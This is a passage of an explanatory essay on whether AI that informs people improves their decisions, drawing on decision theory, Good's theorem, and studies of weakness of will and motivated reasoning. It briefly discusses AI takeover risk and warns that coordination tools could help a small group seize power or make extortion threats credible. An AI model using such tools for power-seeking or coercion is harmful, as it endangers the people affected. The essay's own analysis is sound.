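# Whether AI that makes people more knowledgeable will improve human decisions

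## The claim and the four steps it depends on

Intelligence augmentation means using tools to help people understand and do more while they still make the decisions. Books and search engines already do this to some extent, and some AI researchers expect AI to do far more. A few of them conclude that if people go wrong mainly because they know too little or think too poorly, then AI that informs them should improve human decisions generally, from which mortgage a household chooses to whether a government goes to war.

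Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks, put this view bluntly in March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Near the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast interview in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the host asked what gave him hope. "All the mistakes that humanity makes is because of lack of intelligence really," LeCun replied, and he added lack of knowledge as a related cause. He concluded that making people smarter could only be better, for the same reason that public education, books and the internet are good.

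He has since left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, but still holds the view. At the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he said the most interesting thing his field will build is an amplifier for human intelligence. He expected it to leave people better informed and more able to decide rationally, provided that society deploys it properly. In the 2024 statement, he similarly said that social networks are good too, if someone runs them properly.

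Those riders are easy to skate over, and they change the claim a good deal. "More knowledge can only help" is a claim about knowledge, and it should hold whatever the product. "More knowledge helps if the product is a good one and people use it well" is close to a truism. The version worth testing sits between them: whether more knowledge usually leads to better decisions, given the AI products and the people that actually exist. (LeCun is also unworried about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported in October. That is a separate matter. A perfectly tame machine could still fail to make anyone wiser.)

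### How a decision goes wrong

Decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies rational choice, describes a decision in terms of a person's options, the outcomes each option may lead to, the person's beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and how much each outcome is worth to that person, given their aims. The orthodox rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, is to multiply the worth of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

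A woman who wakes at three in the morning with a tight chest can go to hospital or wait until the doctor's surgery opens. Suppose she loses 1 unit of whatever she cares about (sleep, money, dignity) by spending the night in the emergency department and 100 units if she leaves a heart attack until morning, and that going in time prevents the larger loss. If *p* is the chance that she is having a heart attack, she loses 1 by going and an average of 100 × *p* by waiting, so she should go whenever *p* is above 1 in 100. At 1 in 20, she loses an average of 5 by waiting, so she should go even though the odds are 19 to 1 against a heart attack. The numbers are invented, but most medical choices have roughly this structure.

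She can fail at several points. She may wrongly believe that a heart attack always brings crushing pain, put her chance of having one at 1 in 1,000, and go back to sleep. She would then be reasoning correctly from a false belief. Or she may have the odds right but decide to wait because it's probably nothing, ignoring how much she stands to lose if it isn't. Or she may reason well and conclude that she ought to go to the hospital, but stay in bed because it is warm and hospitals frighten her. Philosophers call this last failure weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best.

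Other failures harm other people but not her. Suppose she knows she has heartburn but tells the nurse she has crushing chest pain so that a doctor will see her ahead of sicker people. Her beliefs are true and her plan works, but her aim is wrong. Or suppose everyone in the city with a tight chest gets the same sound advice on the same night and follows it. The waiting room fills up, and the few who are having heart attacks wait longer for treatment, even though nobody there made a mistake.

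Information directly corrects the false belief, and better reasoning would probably correct the bad inference. It is much less clear whether either would help someone get out of the warm bed. A better understanding of how nurses sort patients would make the queue-jumper more successful at jumping the queue.

The terms therefore need definitions before the evidence. From here on, *knowledge* means true beliefs that a person can use when choosing. *Aims* are what a person wants to bring about, as distinct from what they believe. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, whatever the aim. At the Indian summit, LeCun defined it as the ability to pick up new skills quickly and manage new tasks without training, which also makes no reference to aims.

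*Decision quality* is how well a choice serves the chooser's own aims, given what could have been known at the time. Results are a poor guide to it because a good decision can turn out badly. People still tend to judge decisions by their results, as Baron and Hershey (1988) showed with 20 students in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition, and his physician chose an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of those who have it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were identical and the students knew them. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated the version with the good outcome higher 44% of the time and the version with the bad outcome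 higher 9% of the time. The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the same bias.

So we shouldn't judge AI advice by an anecdote about a good or bad outcome. Because the definition depends on "what could have been known", AI also raises the standard for a good decision, as well as improving the decisions people make. At three in the morning in 1990, the woman with the tight chest had little to consult beyond a medical handbook. Today she can ask her phone, and if she doesn't, her decision is worse by this definition than the same decision would have been then.

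### The chain

To get from "AI informs people" to "human decisions improve and the world is better for it", four things have to be true:

1. AI leaves people knowing more.
2. They then choose better by their own aims.
3. Those aims do not harm others.
4. The choices add up to a good result.

Each step can fail while the others hold. An AI may give wrong answers, or right ones that the reader misunderstands, so the reader knows no more than before. The woman in bed knows enough but still does not go. The queue-jumper chooses well by her own standards but makes someone else worse off. The people crowding the emergency department are well informed and rational and mean no harm, but the night still goes badly.

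LeCun's remarks touch on each of these points, although he does not present them as a chain. On the gain in knowledge, he regards current language models as mostly a more efficient way to get at what humans have already written down, like libraries and search engines before them. He thinks more rational decisions follow from that gain. When Lex Fridman suggested that people are fundamentally good, so that making them smarter just empowers the goodness, LeCun agreed, and he had already argued that bad people with AI will face good people whose AI is no worse. At the summit, he expected societies to work out how best to use the technology for their populations, but admitted that its effect on how countries need to be run is very hard to predict. The chain is therefore a fair reading of his remarks, but it involves more than the slogan about ignorance suggests, because it also depends on people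 being good and societies being competent, which are not matters of knowledge.

All four steps are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If each step holds in 90% of cases and the failures are independent, all four hold in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). A person could therefore find every step plausible and still expect at least one to fail about a third of the time. Independence is a simplification, though. The same careful temperament may help someone both learn and act on what they learn, in which case failures would tend to occur together and all four steps would hold more often.

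The sum also leaves out how much harm a failure does, which differs from step to step. If people learn something and then ignore it, they mostly lose only the time they spent. If they use it to hurt somebody, the world is worse off than if they had stayed ignorant. A false belief picked up from an AI can do damage too, so the contrast isn't perfect. But it explains why LeCun's critics fall into two camps that sound quite different, though a critic can belong to both. Some think that humans err for reasons knowledge does not remove. They dispute the step from knowing to choosing well, and if they are right, the main result is disappointment. Others dispute the assumption about aims because they think knowledge serves harmful aims as readily as good ones. If they are right, the result could be a catastrophe.

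### Better for whom, and who decides

The first two steps concern whether people choose better by their own standards, and the other two whether the results are better for all the people a choice affects, taken together. Decision theory addresses only the first question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside whether the person's desires are appropriate, so a burglar who plans well can count as fully rational.

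Benefits to individual choosers also can't simply be added up to find the benefit to everyone. The encyclopedia gives the example of two travellers who both rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, with the same relative distances between them. One may love Cardiff, while the other may only dislike it less than the alternatives. Their preferences alone don't show which of them gains more from getting Cardiff, so any total requires a further assumption about how to compare people. In practice, most studies avoid the problem by counting things like deaths, dollars or test scores. That is reasonable, but a study showing gains to each user has not yet shown a gain to the public.

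Helping a person decide is also different from deciding for them. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart's research programme for computer-aided thinking, gives the example of an architect who tries out a building on a screen. A computer "clerk" does the sums and the architect makes the choices. LeCun's favourite image leaves open who makes the choices. He says everyone will be the boss of a staff of very smart virtual people who do our bidding and perhaps carry out tasks better than we could. But a real boss may read the staff's briefing before making a decision or simply approve whatever they propose.

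If an AI explains to the woman with the tight chest what her symptoms could mean, and she decides to go, that is augmentation. If it reads her pulse from a watch and calls an ambulance, she may be just as well off, but she has learned nothing. Handing decisions to AI may turn out to be a good idea, but that depends on how good the AI's judgement is and whose aims it serves, so it doesn't support the claim that smarter people make fewer mistakes. Asked whether students would become dependent on AI, LeCun answered that he depends on his glasses. That is a fair reply about dependence, but the comparison only fits AI that leaves decisions to the user, as glasses leave the wearer to choose where to look.

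### Trials and correlations

Much of the evidence comes from comparing people who have more knowledge, schooling or AI help with people who have less. Whether such a comparison is informative depends on how people came to be in each group.

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) demonstrates this unusually clearly because it makes the comparison both ways within one health programme. The study recruited 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and randomly chose 3,300 to be offered the programme. They could have a health screening, fill in a questionnaire about their habits, receive a score card showing what to improve, and take classes, with small payments for taking part. The other 1,534 got none of this in the first year. Among the 3,300, those who completed the screening and questionnaire went on to spend about $138 a month less on medical care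 than those who did not. An employer looking at that figure would conclude that the programme works.

In the lottery comparison, however, people who were offered the programme, whether or not they joined, spent $10.80 a month more than people who were not, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The joiners were already healthier before the programme began. In the preceding year they had spent $1,384 less than the non-joiners, and they were more likely to use the campus gym. Adjusting for a long list of known differences only narrowed the gap between joiners and non-joiners to about $104 a month.

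When researchers randomise who gets the offer, and enough people take part, the two groups start out alike on average in health, money, caution and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference too big to be chance must then come from the offer. A correlation alone can't show that AI caused a difference. People who consult an AI before signing a mortgage may be the sort who would have read the small print anyway. If so, a survey finding that AI users get better mortgages would mostly reflect how careful those people are.

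Selection can also make a correlation understate an effect. Researchers can't randomly assign who leaves school at 16, so economists look for natural experiments, in which chance does something similar. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes one that Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger found in American school rules. Children born in the same calendar year started school on the same date but could leave on reaching a certain birthday, so those born early in the year could leave with less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, each extra year of education went with 7% higher earnings, but the estimate based on birth dates put the actual effect at 9%. That estimate applies only to people whose schooling the rule changed because they left when the law let them, not to those who would have gone to university regardless.

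Trials have the same kind of limits. Jones and colleagues measured one programme's effect on volunteers at one university. A second trial, at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, also found no effect on health or medical spending after 18 months, though employees reported more regular exercise. *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs*, a summary of both trials by the research network J-PAL, acknowledges that the people with the most to gain may not have joined.

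The last step is harder to test. A trial that gives good advice about chest pain to 500 people in a large city can show whether those 500 choose better. It cannot show what happens when everybody has the advice, because 500 people are too few to crowd the emergency department. The BJ's trial addressed a small part of this problem by randomly assigning whole worksites, which lets colleagues influence one another. To measure the effect on crowding, researchers would have to randomly assign whole cities.

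## The case that ignorance is the main cause of error

People have blamed human error on ignorance for at least 2,400 years. In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924), Socrates argues that people who say they were overcome by pleasure have really misjudged amounts of pleasure and pain. He rejects the common belief that someone can know what is best and still do something else because passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear takes over.

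Socrates begins with what people mean when they call a pleasure bad. Drinking is pleasant at the time, but people call it bad because it later brings disease and poverty, which hurt. Likewise, they call military service and cautery good, although both hurt, because they later bring safety to the city and health to the patient. He infers that people use a single scale, on which pleasure counts for a choice and pain counts against it, regardless of when either comes.

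People often say that a man did what he knew to be bad because pleasure overcame him. If pleasure is simply what people mean by good, then he did what he knew to be bad because the good overcame him, which sounds absurd. Socrates can make sense of this only as the man accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Nobody who could see both amounts would agree to that, so he must have misjudged them. Socrates explains that pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger when they are near, so tonight's wine looks larger than next year's illness. An art of measurement would correct for the distance. The drinker lacked that art, so ignorance overcame him. Socrates concludes that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is the worse option.

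On Socrates' account, a woman who stays in bed with a tight chest is misjudging her situation rather than lacking willpower. She may be able to recite the odds, but she gives too much weight to the comfort of bed because it is immediate, and too little to a heart attack that is hours away. Knowledge in his sense therefore has to include the ability to weigh the facts correctly at the moment of choice. This makes his thesis harder to refute, but also harder to test. If every bad choice proves that the person didn't truly know, no experiment could count against the thesis. But it could turn out false if knowledge just means usable true beliefs.

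Socrates' argument also relies on an unproven assumption. He infers that anyone who made a bad trade must have misjudged it, which follows only if people always choose what looks best to them. The ordinary view he set out to refute is that they sometimes don't.

So far the argument covers only choices that are bad for the chooser. Socrates extends it to conduct in general by getting his listeners to agree that every honourable act is also good and pleasant for the person who does it. A coward who refuses to go to war has then made a mistake about what is dreadful, and courage is a kind of knowledge. The extension depends heavily on the premise that honourable acts always benefit the person who does them. Without it, the person who jumps the queue at the hospital has correctly judged what is good for them.

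The sophists like the argument, since they are paid to teach. Protagoras says it would be disgraceful for him of all people to deny that wisdom and knowledge are the highest of human things, and Socrates teases the public for being too stingy to pay sophists to cure its ignorance. The best-known modern versions also come from people whose business is supplying intelligence, which is a reason to check their reasoning but doesn't make it wrong.

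### Making expertise cheap

Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI teaches courses on AI, thinks we are much better off with more intelligence in the world, whether human or artificial. He made this case in *The World Needs More Intelligence*, a letter he wrote after a year of public warnings that AI might cause human extinction. He recommends asking whether we are better off with more intelligence or less as a guide to thinking about AI generally.

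Ng defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions. By that definition, more intelligence can hardly lead to worse decisions. But he also grants that people can use intelligence for nefarious purposes, so by "good" he must mean good for whoever is deciding. Whether the world benefits is a separate question, and his evidence is that people getting smarter and more educated has been a major driver of progress over many centuries.

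His economic point is better. Skilled doctors and patient tutors are expensive because raising and training knowledgeable people costs a lot. AI could make that kind of help cheap for everyone. A rich man with a tight chest can call his own physician at three in the morning. The woman in bed may be just as sensible and still choose worse, because she has nobody to call. If many bad decisions are like hers, making existing advice cheaper would help people choose better without their having to change.

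Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the case more forcefully in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for his firm a16z. He cites research linking intelligence to better results in life, from income to parenting, and credits intelligence with raising the standard of living some 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He argues that AI can augment human intelligence, giving every child a tutor and every leader an adviser. The advisers may matter more because a leader's decisions affect everyone they lead, so one better-informed minister could do more good than thousands of better-informed shoppers. Andreessen concludes that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation.

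Both men cite the history of civilisation as evidence, but it supports them less directly than they suggest. A modern farmer is far richer than a Bronze Age one mainly because other people invented fertiliser and tractors. His wealth shows what knowledge does when it accumulates in tools and techniques, but not that he makes better decisions with what is available to him, which is what decision quality measures. AI might speed up invention enormously without making people any better at deciding whom to marry or whether to go to war.

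Cheap expertise should do a lot of good if ignorance causes a large share of our mistakes, experts often know the remedy, and most people can't afford expertise. This holds even if people are also lazy and short-tempered, so the case doesn't depend on LeCun's claim that *all* our mistakes come from lack of intelligence. Ng himself doesn't think intelligence is the only thing that matters, and lists sharing the wealth, the effect on jobs and preventing evil uses as further problems.

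### What a forecast is worth

Decision theorists have proved that free information never lowers the result a single rational decision-maker can expect, which seems to put this intuition beyond doubt.

Suppose a farmer must decide what to sow before she knows when the rain will come. Early and late rain are equally likely. Crop A pays 100 if the rain is early and 20 if it is late, while crop B pays 60 either way. Without a forecast she expects 60 from A (half of 100 plus half of 20) and 60 from B, so she has no reason to prefer either crop.

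Now suppose she gets a free forecast that is right 75% of the time in both early and late years. After a forecast of early rain, crop A is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, so she sows A. After a forecast of late rain, A is worth only 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40, so she sows B and gets 60. She gets each forecast half the time, so she expects 70 on average. A perfect forecast would bring her 100 in early years and 60 in late ones, for an average of 80. The *value of information* is how much better a chooser can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Here it is 10 for the 75% forecast and 20 for the perfect one.

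In one year out of eight, the forecast is for early rain and she sows A, but the rain comes late and she gets 20 instead of the 60 she would have got from B. She will wish she hadn't listened to the forecast in those years, even though her decision was a good one.

To see why the forecast can't lower her expectations, split each crop's expected 60 between the two forecasts she might get:

| | Forecast of early rain | Forecast of late rain | Total |
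|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Crop B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Whichever crop is better | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Without the forecast, she has to pick one crop and take its total. With it, she can take the larger number in each column, and the sum of those can never be smaller than either crop's total. At worst, the same crop is worth more in both columns and she sows what she would have sown anyway. If crop B paid 85, for example, she would sow it every year, because A is worth only 80 even after a forecast of early rain. The 75% forecast would then neither help nor hurt her.

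The British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. One probability of winning takes account only of the champion jockey, another takes account of everything the bettor knows, and each is correct relative to its own evidence. Why prefer the one that rests on more? Write *u*(*a*, *h*) for what act *a* is worth if hypothesis *h* is true. Someone who chooses without looking at the new evidence can expect at most

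max over *a* of Σₕ P(*h*) × *u*(*a*, *h*),

and someone who looks first, then picks the best act for each possible finding *e*, can expect

Σₑ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σₕ P(*h* given *e*) × *u*(*a*, *h*)].

Good showed that looking at the evidence before choosing is always at least as good as choosing without it, and is better unless the same act would be best whatever the finding. Torsell traces the idea to earlier work by others, citing an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and the statistician L. J. Savage in 1954.

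David Blackwell, another statistician, worked out in papers of 1951 and 1953 when one source of information is at least as good as another for everybody, whatever they want and whatever they already believe. This holds exactly when the poorer source amounts to a randomly scrambled copy of the better one. The 75% forecast is such a copy, because anyone could produce it by reversing the perfect forecast at random one time in four. So no farmer should prefer it to the perfect forecast, whatever crops they grow.

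Many real sources aren't related in this way. A family doctor may notice things that an AI misses, and the AI may know of diseases the doctor has never seen. Adding the AI's advice to the doctor's can't hurt a perfectly rational patient, but replacing the doctor with the AI can, even if the AI is right more often, because some patients will have a problem that only the doctor would have spotted. In the theorem, "more information" means information added to what you already had, and people who turn to a chatbot don't always keep their other sources.

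### The conditions

Someone can accept the mathematics and still disagree with LeCun. The theorem applies when the chooser's aims stay fixed, she reasons correctly about what she learns, she is free to ignore it, she gives up nothing to get it, and nobody else acts differently because she has it. The dispute is about whether those conditions hold for real people using AI products. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), which examines the proof and its assumptions, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false.

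Reasoning correctly includes knowing how far to trust the source. The farmer's expected 70 comes from her own probabilities. Suppose she believes the forecast is right 75% of the time, but it is right only 40% of the time. If she follows it, she will average 56, which is 4 less than if she had never heard it. If she knew the true figure, she could average more than 60 by doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests. Someone who consults a confident but unreliable AI is in the same position. The farmer also has to act on her conclusion. Socrates tried to prove that people always take the option they judge best, whereas Good could assume it because he was describing a rational agent.

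The freedom to ignore information matters most when advice comes with pressure to follow it. In the earlier case where crop B pays 85, if the farmer's bank will lend only when she sows whatever the forecast favours, she averages 82.5 instead of 85, because she must sow A after every forecast of early rain. An employee whose manager wants a written explanation each time she overrides the software faces a milder form of this pressure.

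Information is "free" only if getting it takes nothing the chooser minds losing, including time, peace of mind and the pleasure of not knowing how a novel ends. If the farmer spends a week of the sowing season studying forecasts, and that week is worth 12 to her, a gain of 10 leaves her worse off. AI has made many answers nearly free to obtain, though checking them still takes effort.

The proof assumes that the farmer's aims stay fixed, which is easy to overlook. It compares her prospects with and without the forecast on one scale of value. If an app also persuades her to care about record yields more than a steady income, she may be delighted with a gamble she would once have refused, and there is no longer a common scale for judging whether she has gained. The proof also assumes that other people's reactions don't change the payoffs. If every farmer in the district sows crop A on the same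 forecast, the price may fall and the crop will no longer pay 100.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, as when the farmer half-hears the forecast on a crackling radio and becomes only somewhat more confident of early rain. But Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, found that, given plausible existing theories of choice, the theorem doesn't carry over to people whose beliefs are imprecise. If the farmer can say only that the chance of early rain is between 30% and 70%, she has no guarantee that free evidence is always worth having. This restriction affects the largest decisions, such as whether to go to war or how fast to develop a new technology, since hardly anyone can give exact odds for those.

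Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem supports only the claim that knowing more helps people choose better by their own aims. This includes people whose aims harm others, such as burglars.

### Tools built for better judgement

Some people who share much of LeCun's diagnosis draw a more careful conclusion. They want developers to build AI specifically to improve judgement, forecasting and public reasoning, and they expect the gains to come from tools that are well designed for that purpose.

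In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), the careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, don't foresee the consequences, or fail to find a solution that is less harmful for everyone. It thinks truly malicious actors are not that common. Its examples of well-meant harm include companies that pollute rivers, which seems too generous to them. A company may know exactly what its waste does downstream and carry on because other people bear the harm. But the charity also counts failed negotiation among the causes, so its diagnosis is broader than ignorance and leaves room for such cases. It therefore proposes AI tools such as fact-checkers and forecasters to help people find out what is true, and other tools to help rival parties strike and verify agreements.

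In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". He thinks the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover, but many underestimate the risk. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's judgement, and it leaves some risk that better beliefs wouldn't remove.

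Besides knowledgeable AI, Finnveden wants systems that are better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. He also suspects it would be good if AI's ability to understand and predict the world developed ahead of its ability to build new technologies. He argues that developers won't get either automatically, because it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

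Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes what such tools might look like. One would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Another would show a speaker's track record on a topic, with a warning if it was bad. "Guardian angels" would run in the background and alert people who are about to do something they might regret. Someone who needs that alert may already know what they ought to do, so the design at least allows for errors that information alone wouldn't fix. *Design sketches* also accepts that deep disagreements about values might remain.

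The forecasting tool is the closest to the farmer's case. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), the instalment on strategic awareness, describes how it might work. A user types an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions whose answers will eventually be known, looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for whatever is special about this case, and gives probabilities with an explanation. *Design sketches* rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. It adds that language models are inconsistently calibrated, meaning that events they call 75% likely may not happen 75% of the time, and that they often don't recognise when a question lies outside their experience, as some of the most important questions do. People who trust the tool too much end up like the farmer with the 40% forecast,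 so the paper recommends publishing the tool's record by subject.

The evidence so far makes it hard to say how much an AI tool's design affects the quality of its advice. *AI for life strategy advice* (2026) is a first-person test of eight AI tools and set-ups by a man with a doctorate in philosophy. He asked each to suggest improvements to his life goals and scored the answers from −5 to +5. Three commercial guidance products scored −2, 0 and 1, and ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude scored 0 and 1. The best result and one of the two worst came from giving the same long set of instructions to successive versions of Claude. The older version followed them, told him his goals were a defence against grief, and scored −2. The newer one objected that the instructions contradicted themselves, agreed to role-play them anyway, drifted back into its usual style, and scored 4. One man's scores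 for advice about his own life can't settle the question. But if the pattern held more widely, the quality of advice would vary a great deal between tools that look alike, and products built to give life guidance wouldn't necessarily be good at it.

These proposals also differ from Ng's and Andreessen's on timing. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that a head start of a few months could matter if tools for spotting or containing a danger then arrived before the AI capability that creates it. Increasing the world's intelligence is therefore too crude a goal, because the order in which abilities arrive could decide the outcome. The article also warns that better coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power, or help someone extort others by making threats more credible.

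These writers care a good deal about who gets the tools. The forecasting proposal warns that if better answers keep requiring more computing power, the richest actors could use their better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else. 80,000 Hours wants enough people to have the tools that no single group gains a dangerous advantage, but it doesn't recommend the work as widely as more established careers, and suggests a few hundred people for now. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a few companies controlling everyone's information through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than any other, and his remedy is to release AI openly. The toolmakers would also want to know which AI is involved and what it helps people do.

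Forethought's *AI for epistemics* (2026) argues that the effects of early choices could compound. People with good reasoning tools can more easily recognise and adopt better ones, while people with a distorted picture of the world may reject whatever would correct it, as cults encourage their members to do. A reader replied that AI was already improving fastest in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and had helped much less with philosophy and long-term strategy, where wrong answers are hard to detect quickly. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it identifies a real difficulty for anyone hoping that AI will make leaders wiser. Another reader thought that most of the task might be motivating more people to try, more of the time, to understand things accurately.

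## The case that people err for reasons knowledge does not remove

Some of LeCun's critics think that people often have the knowledge they need, or could easily get it, but still make bad decisions. People may fail to act on what they know, interpret it to fit a conclusion they like, avoid learning relevant facts, or combine facts badly.

### Failing to act on knowledge

Aristotle wrote in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC, that Socrates' argument plainly contradicts what we see people do. But he thought Socrates was partly right, so he asked in what sense a weak-willed person knows better.

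Aristotle points out that a person can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep, mad or drunk does. A drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and a new student can repeat the statements of a science, without understanding them. Strong desire puts people in a similar state. A man may believe that he shouldn't eat sweets and also that sweet things are pleasant. When he sees a cake, both beliefs apply to it, but his appetite leads him to act on the second, and he eats it even though he could still state the rule. Aristotle concludes that desire doesn't overpower knowledge in the full sense, which is roughly what Socrates wanted to show.

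Socrates and Aristotle differ more about the cure. Socrates' drinker needs an art of measurement, which a good enough teacher could supply. Aristotle thinks the weak-willed man recovers his knowledge much as a drunk sobers up. Someone who does wrong because he thinks it right may stop once you persuade him otherwise, but you have nothing to add if he already agrees with you and does it anyway. Aristotle illustrates this with a proverb: if you are choking on water, what will you wash it down with? On this view, the woman who stays in bed with a tight chest can recite the odds of a heart attack without taking them in, as a drunk can recite Empedocles.

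Smoking is a modern example. In 2022, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American adults who smoked wanted to stop and about half tried to, but fewer than one in ten succeeded. More information about lung cancer would tell them little they don't already know. Smoking is an extreme case because nicotine is addictive, but many people also fail to save, exercise or go to bed when they intend to.

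Knowledge has had some effect on smoking, though. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and lung cancer, and about 12% did in 2022. Taxes, smoking bans and changing social norms also contributed, and their effects are hard to separate from that of the evidence. Still, evidence that doesn't get a smoker to quit can keep the smoker's children from starting.

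If the woman in bed has the knowledge but isn't using it, as Aristotle's diagnosis suggests, AI might also help by bringing it back to mind. For example, her phone could prompt her at three in the morning to consider what she would tell a friend with the same symptoms. The "guardian angels" that Forethought proposes would work like this.

### Reasoning toward a preferred answer

A weak-willed person at least sees what she ought to do. Motivated reasoning, which is steered toward a conclusion the person already wants, can stop her from seeing it. For example, someone with chest pain who dreads hospitals has a motive to decide that the pain is only heartburn.

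In the best-known experiment on the subject, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers to interpret. Some participants read that medical researchers had tried a new cream on people with skin rashes and counted how many got better or worse over two weeks:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
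| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About three cream users got better for each one who got worse, compared with about five among people who didn't use the cream, so the cream users did worse. People may conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. The researchers picked the figures so that both common shortcuts, comparing along the top row or down the first column, give that wrong answer.

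Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime fell and where it rose. In both versions, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban helped and sometimes that it did harm. They also measured everyone's politics and numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a tendency to use it.

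Kahan and colleagues studied why Americans disagree about facts such as whether gun bans reduce crime. If they disagree because many people can't follow the evidence, the most numerate should disagree least. But the most numerate might disagree most if people use their abilities to defend what their own side believes. On a problem about a skin cream, more numerate people did much better, and politics made no real difference. On a problem about gun bans, people did better when the right answer suited their politics, by an estimated 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. The researchers think highly numerate people stop at the easy answer when they like it and do the harder calculation when they don't.

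If that were generally true, making people better at reasoning would drive them further apart on the questions they already fight over. Follow-up studies are much less alarming. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale, with the analysis planned in advance. They again found that people read the numbers in line with their politics, but found no good evidence that this tendency grows with numeracy. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 Western Europeans using figures about immigration. They reported the same basic effect, but the highly numerate were no more polarised than the rest.

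Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, object to the design itself. Democrats and Republicans differ in their loyalties, but also in what they already believe about guns, and prior beliefs affect how anybody reads new data. If your bathroom scales say you lost 20 kilos overnight, you step on them again, which you wouldn't do if they showed your usual weight. This selective checking is reasonable and doesn't involve political loyalty. In three studies of their own, Tappin and colleagues statistically separated the two influences. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but they found no evidence that cleverness strengthened its effect. Cleverness did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of prior beliefs.

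People with opposite politics read the same table differently, even when they are clever. The claim that cleverness makes partisanship worse remains unproven. Even in the original data, more able people were not worse informed overall. Among the most numerate tenth, 57% solved the gun problem, compared with 41% of all participants who solved the problem they were given.

Kahan and colleagues also think the conditions for this kind of reasoning are rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on most such questions people of every level of ability hold views that fit the evidence. People start to reason this way when a belief about a fact becomes a sign of membership in a group. This happens with few facts, but they include some about climate change, nuclear waste and guns, where a mistaken policy affects everyone.

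### Choosing not to know

People can protect a comfortable belief with much less effort by avoiding evidence against it. Wilful ignorance means avoiding free information because it would be unwelcome or would create an obligation. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber found a simple way to produce it in a laboratory. Each participant could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters gave up the extra dollar.

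In another version, participants saw only their own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out which applied, for free. About 44% didn't click. When the original payoffs applied, only a little over a third of participants chose the even split.

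Someone who cared about the stranger's welfare should have wanted to know, because the answer was free and could change the best choice. Many of the generous people in the first version seem to have mainly wanted to avoid being knowingly unfair. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a variant that supports this reading. Two people made the choice together, and the unfair split happened only if both picked it. Both had full information, but each was much more likely to choose selfishly, apparently because nobody could single out either of them for blame.

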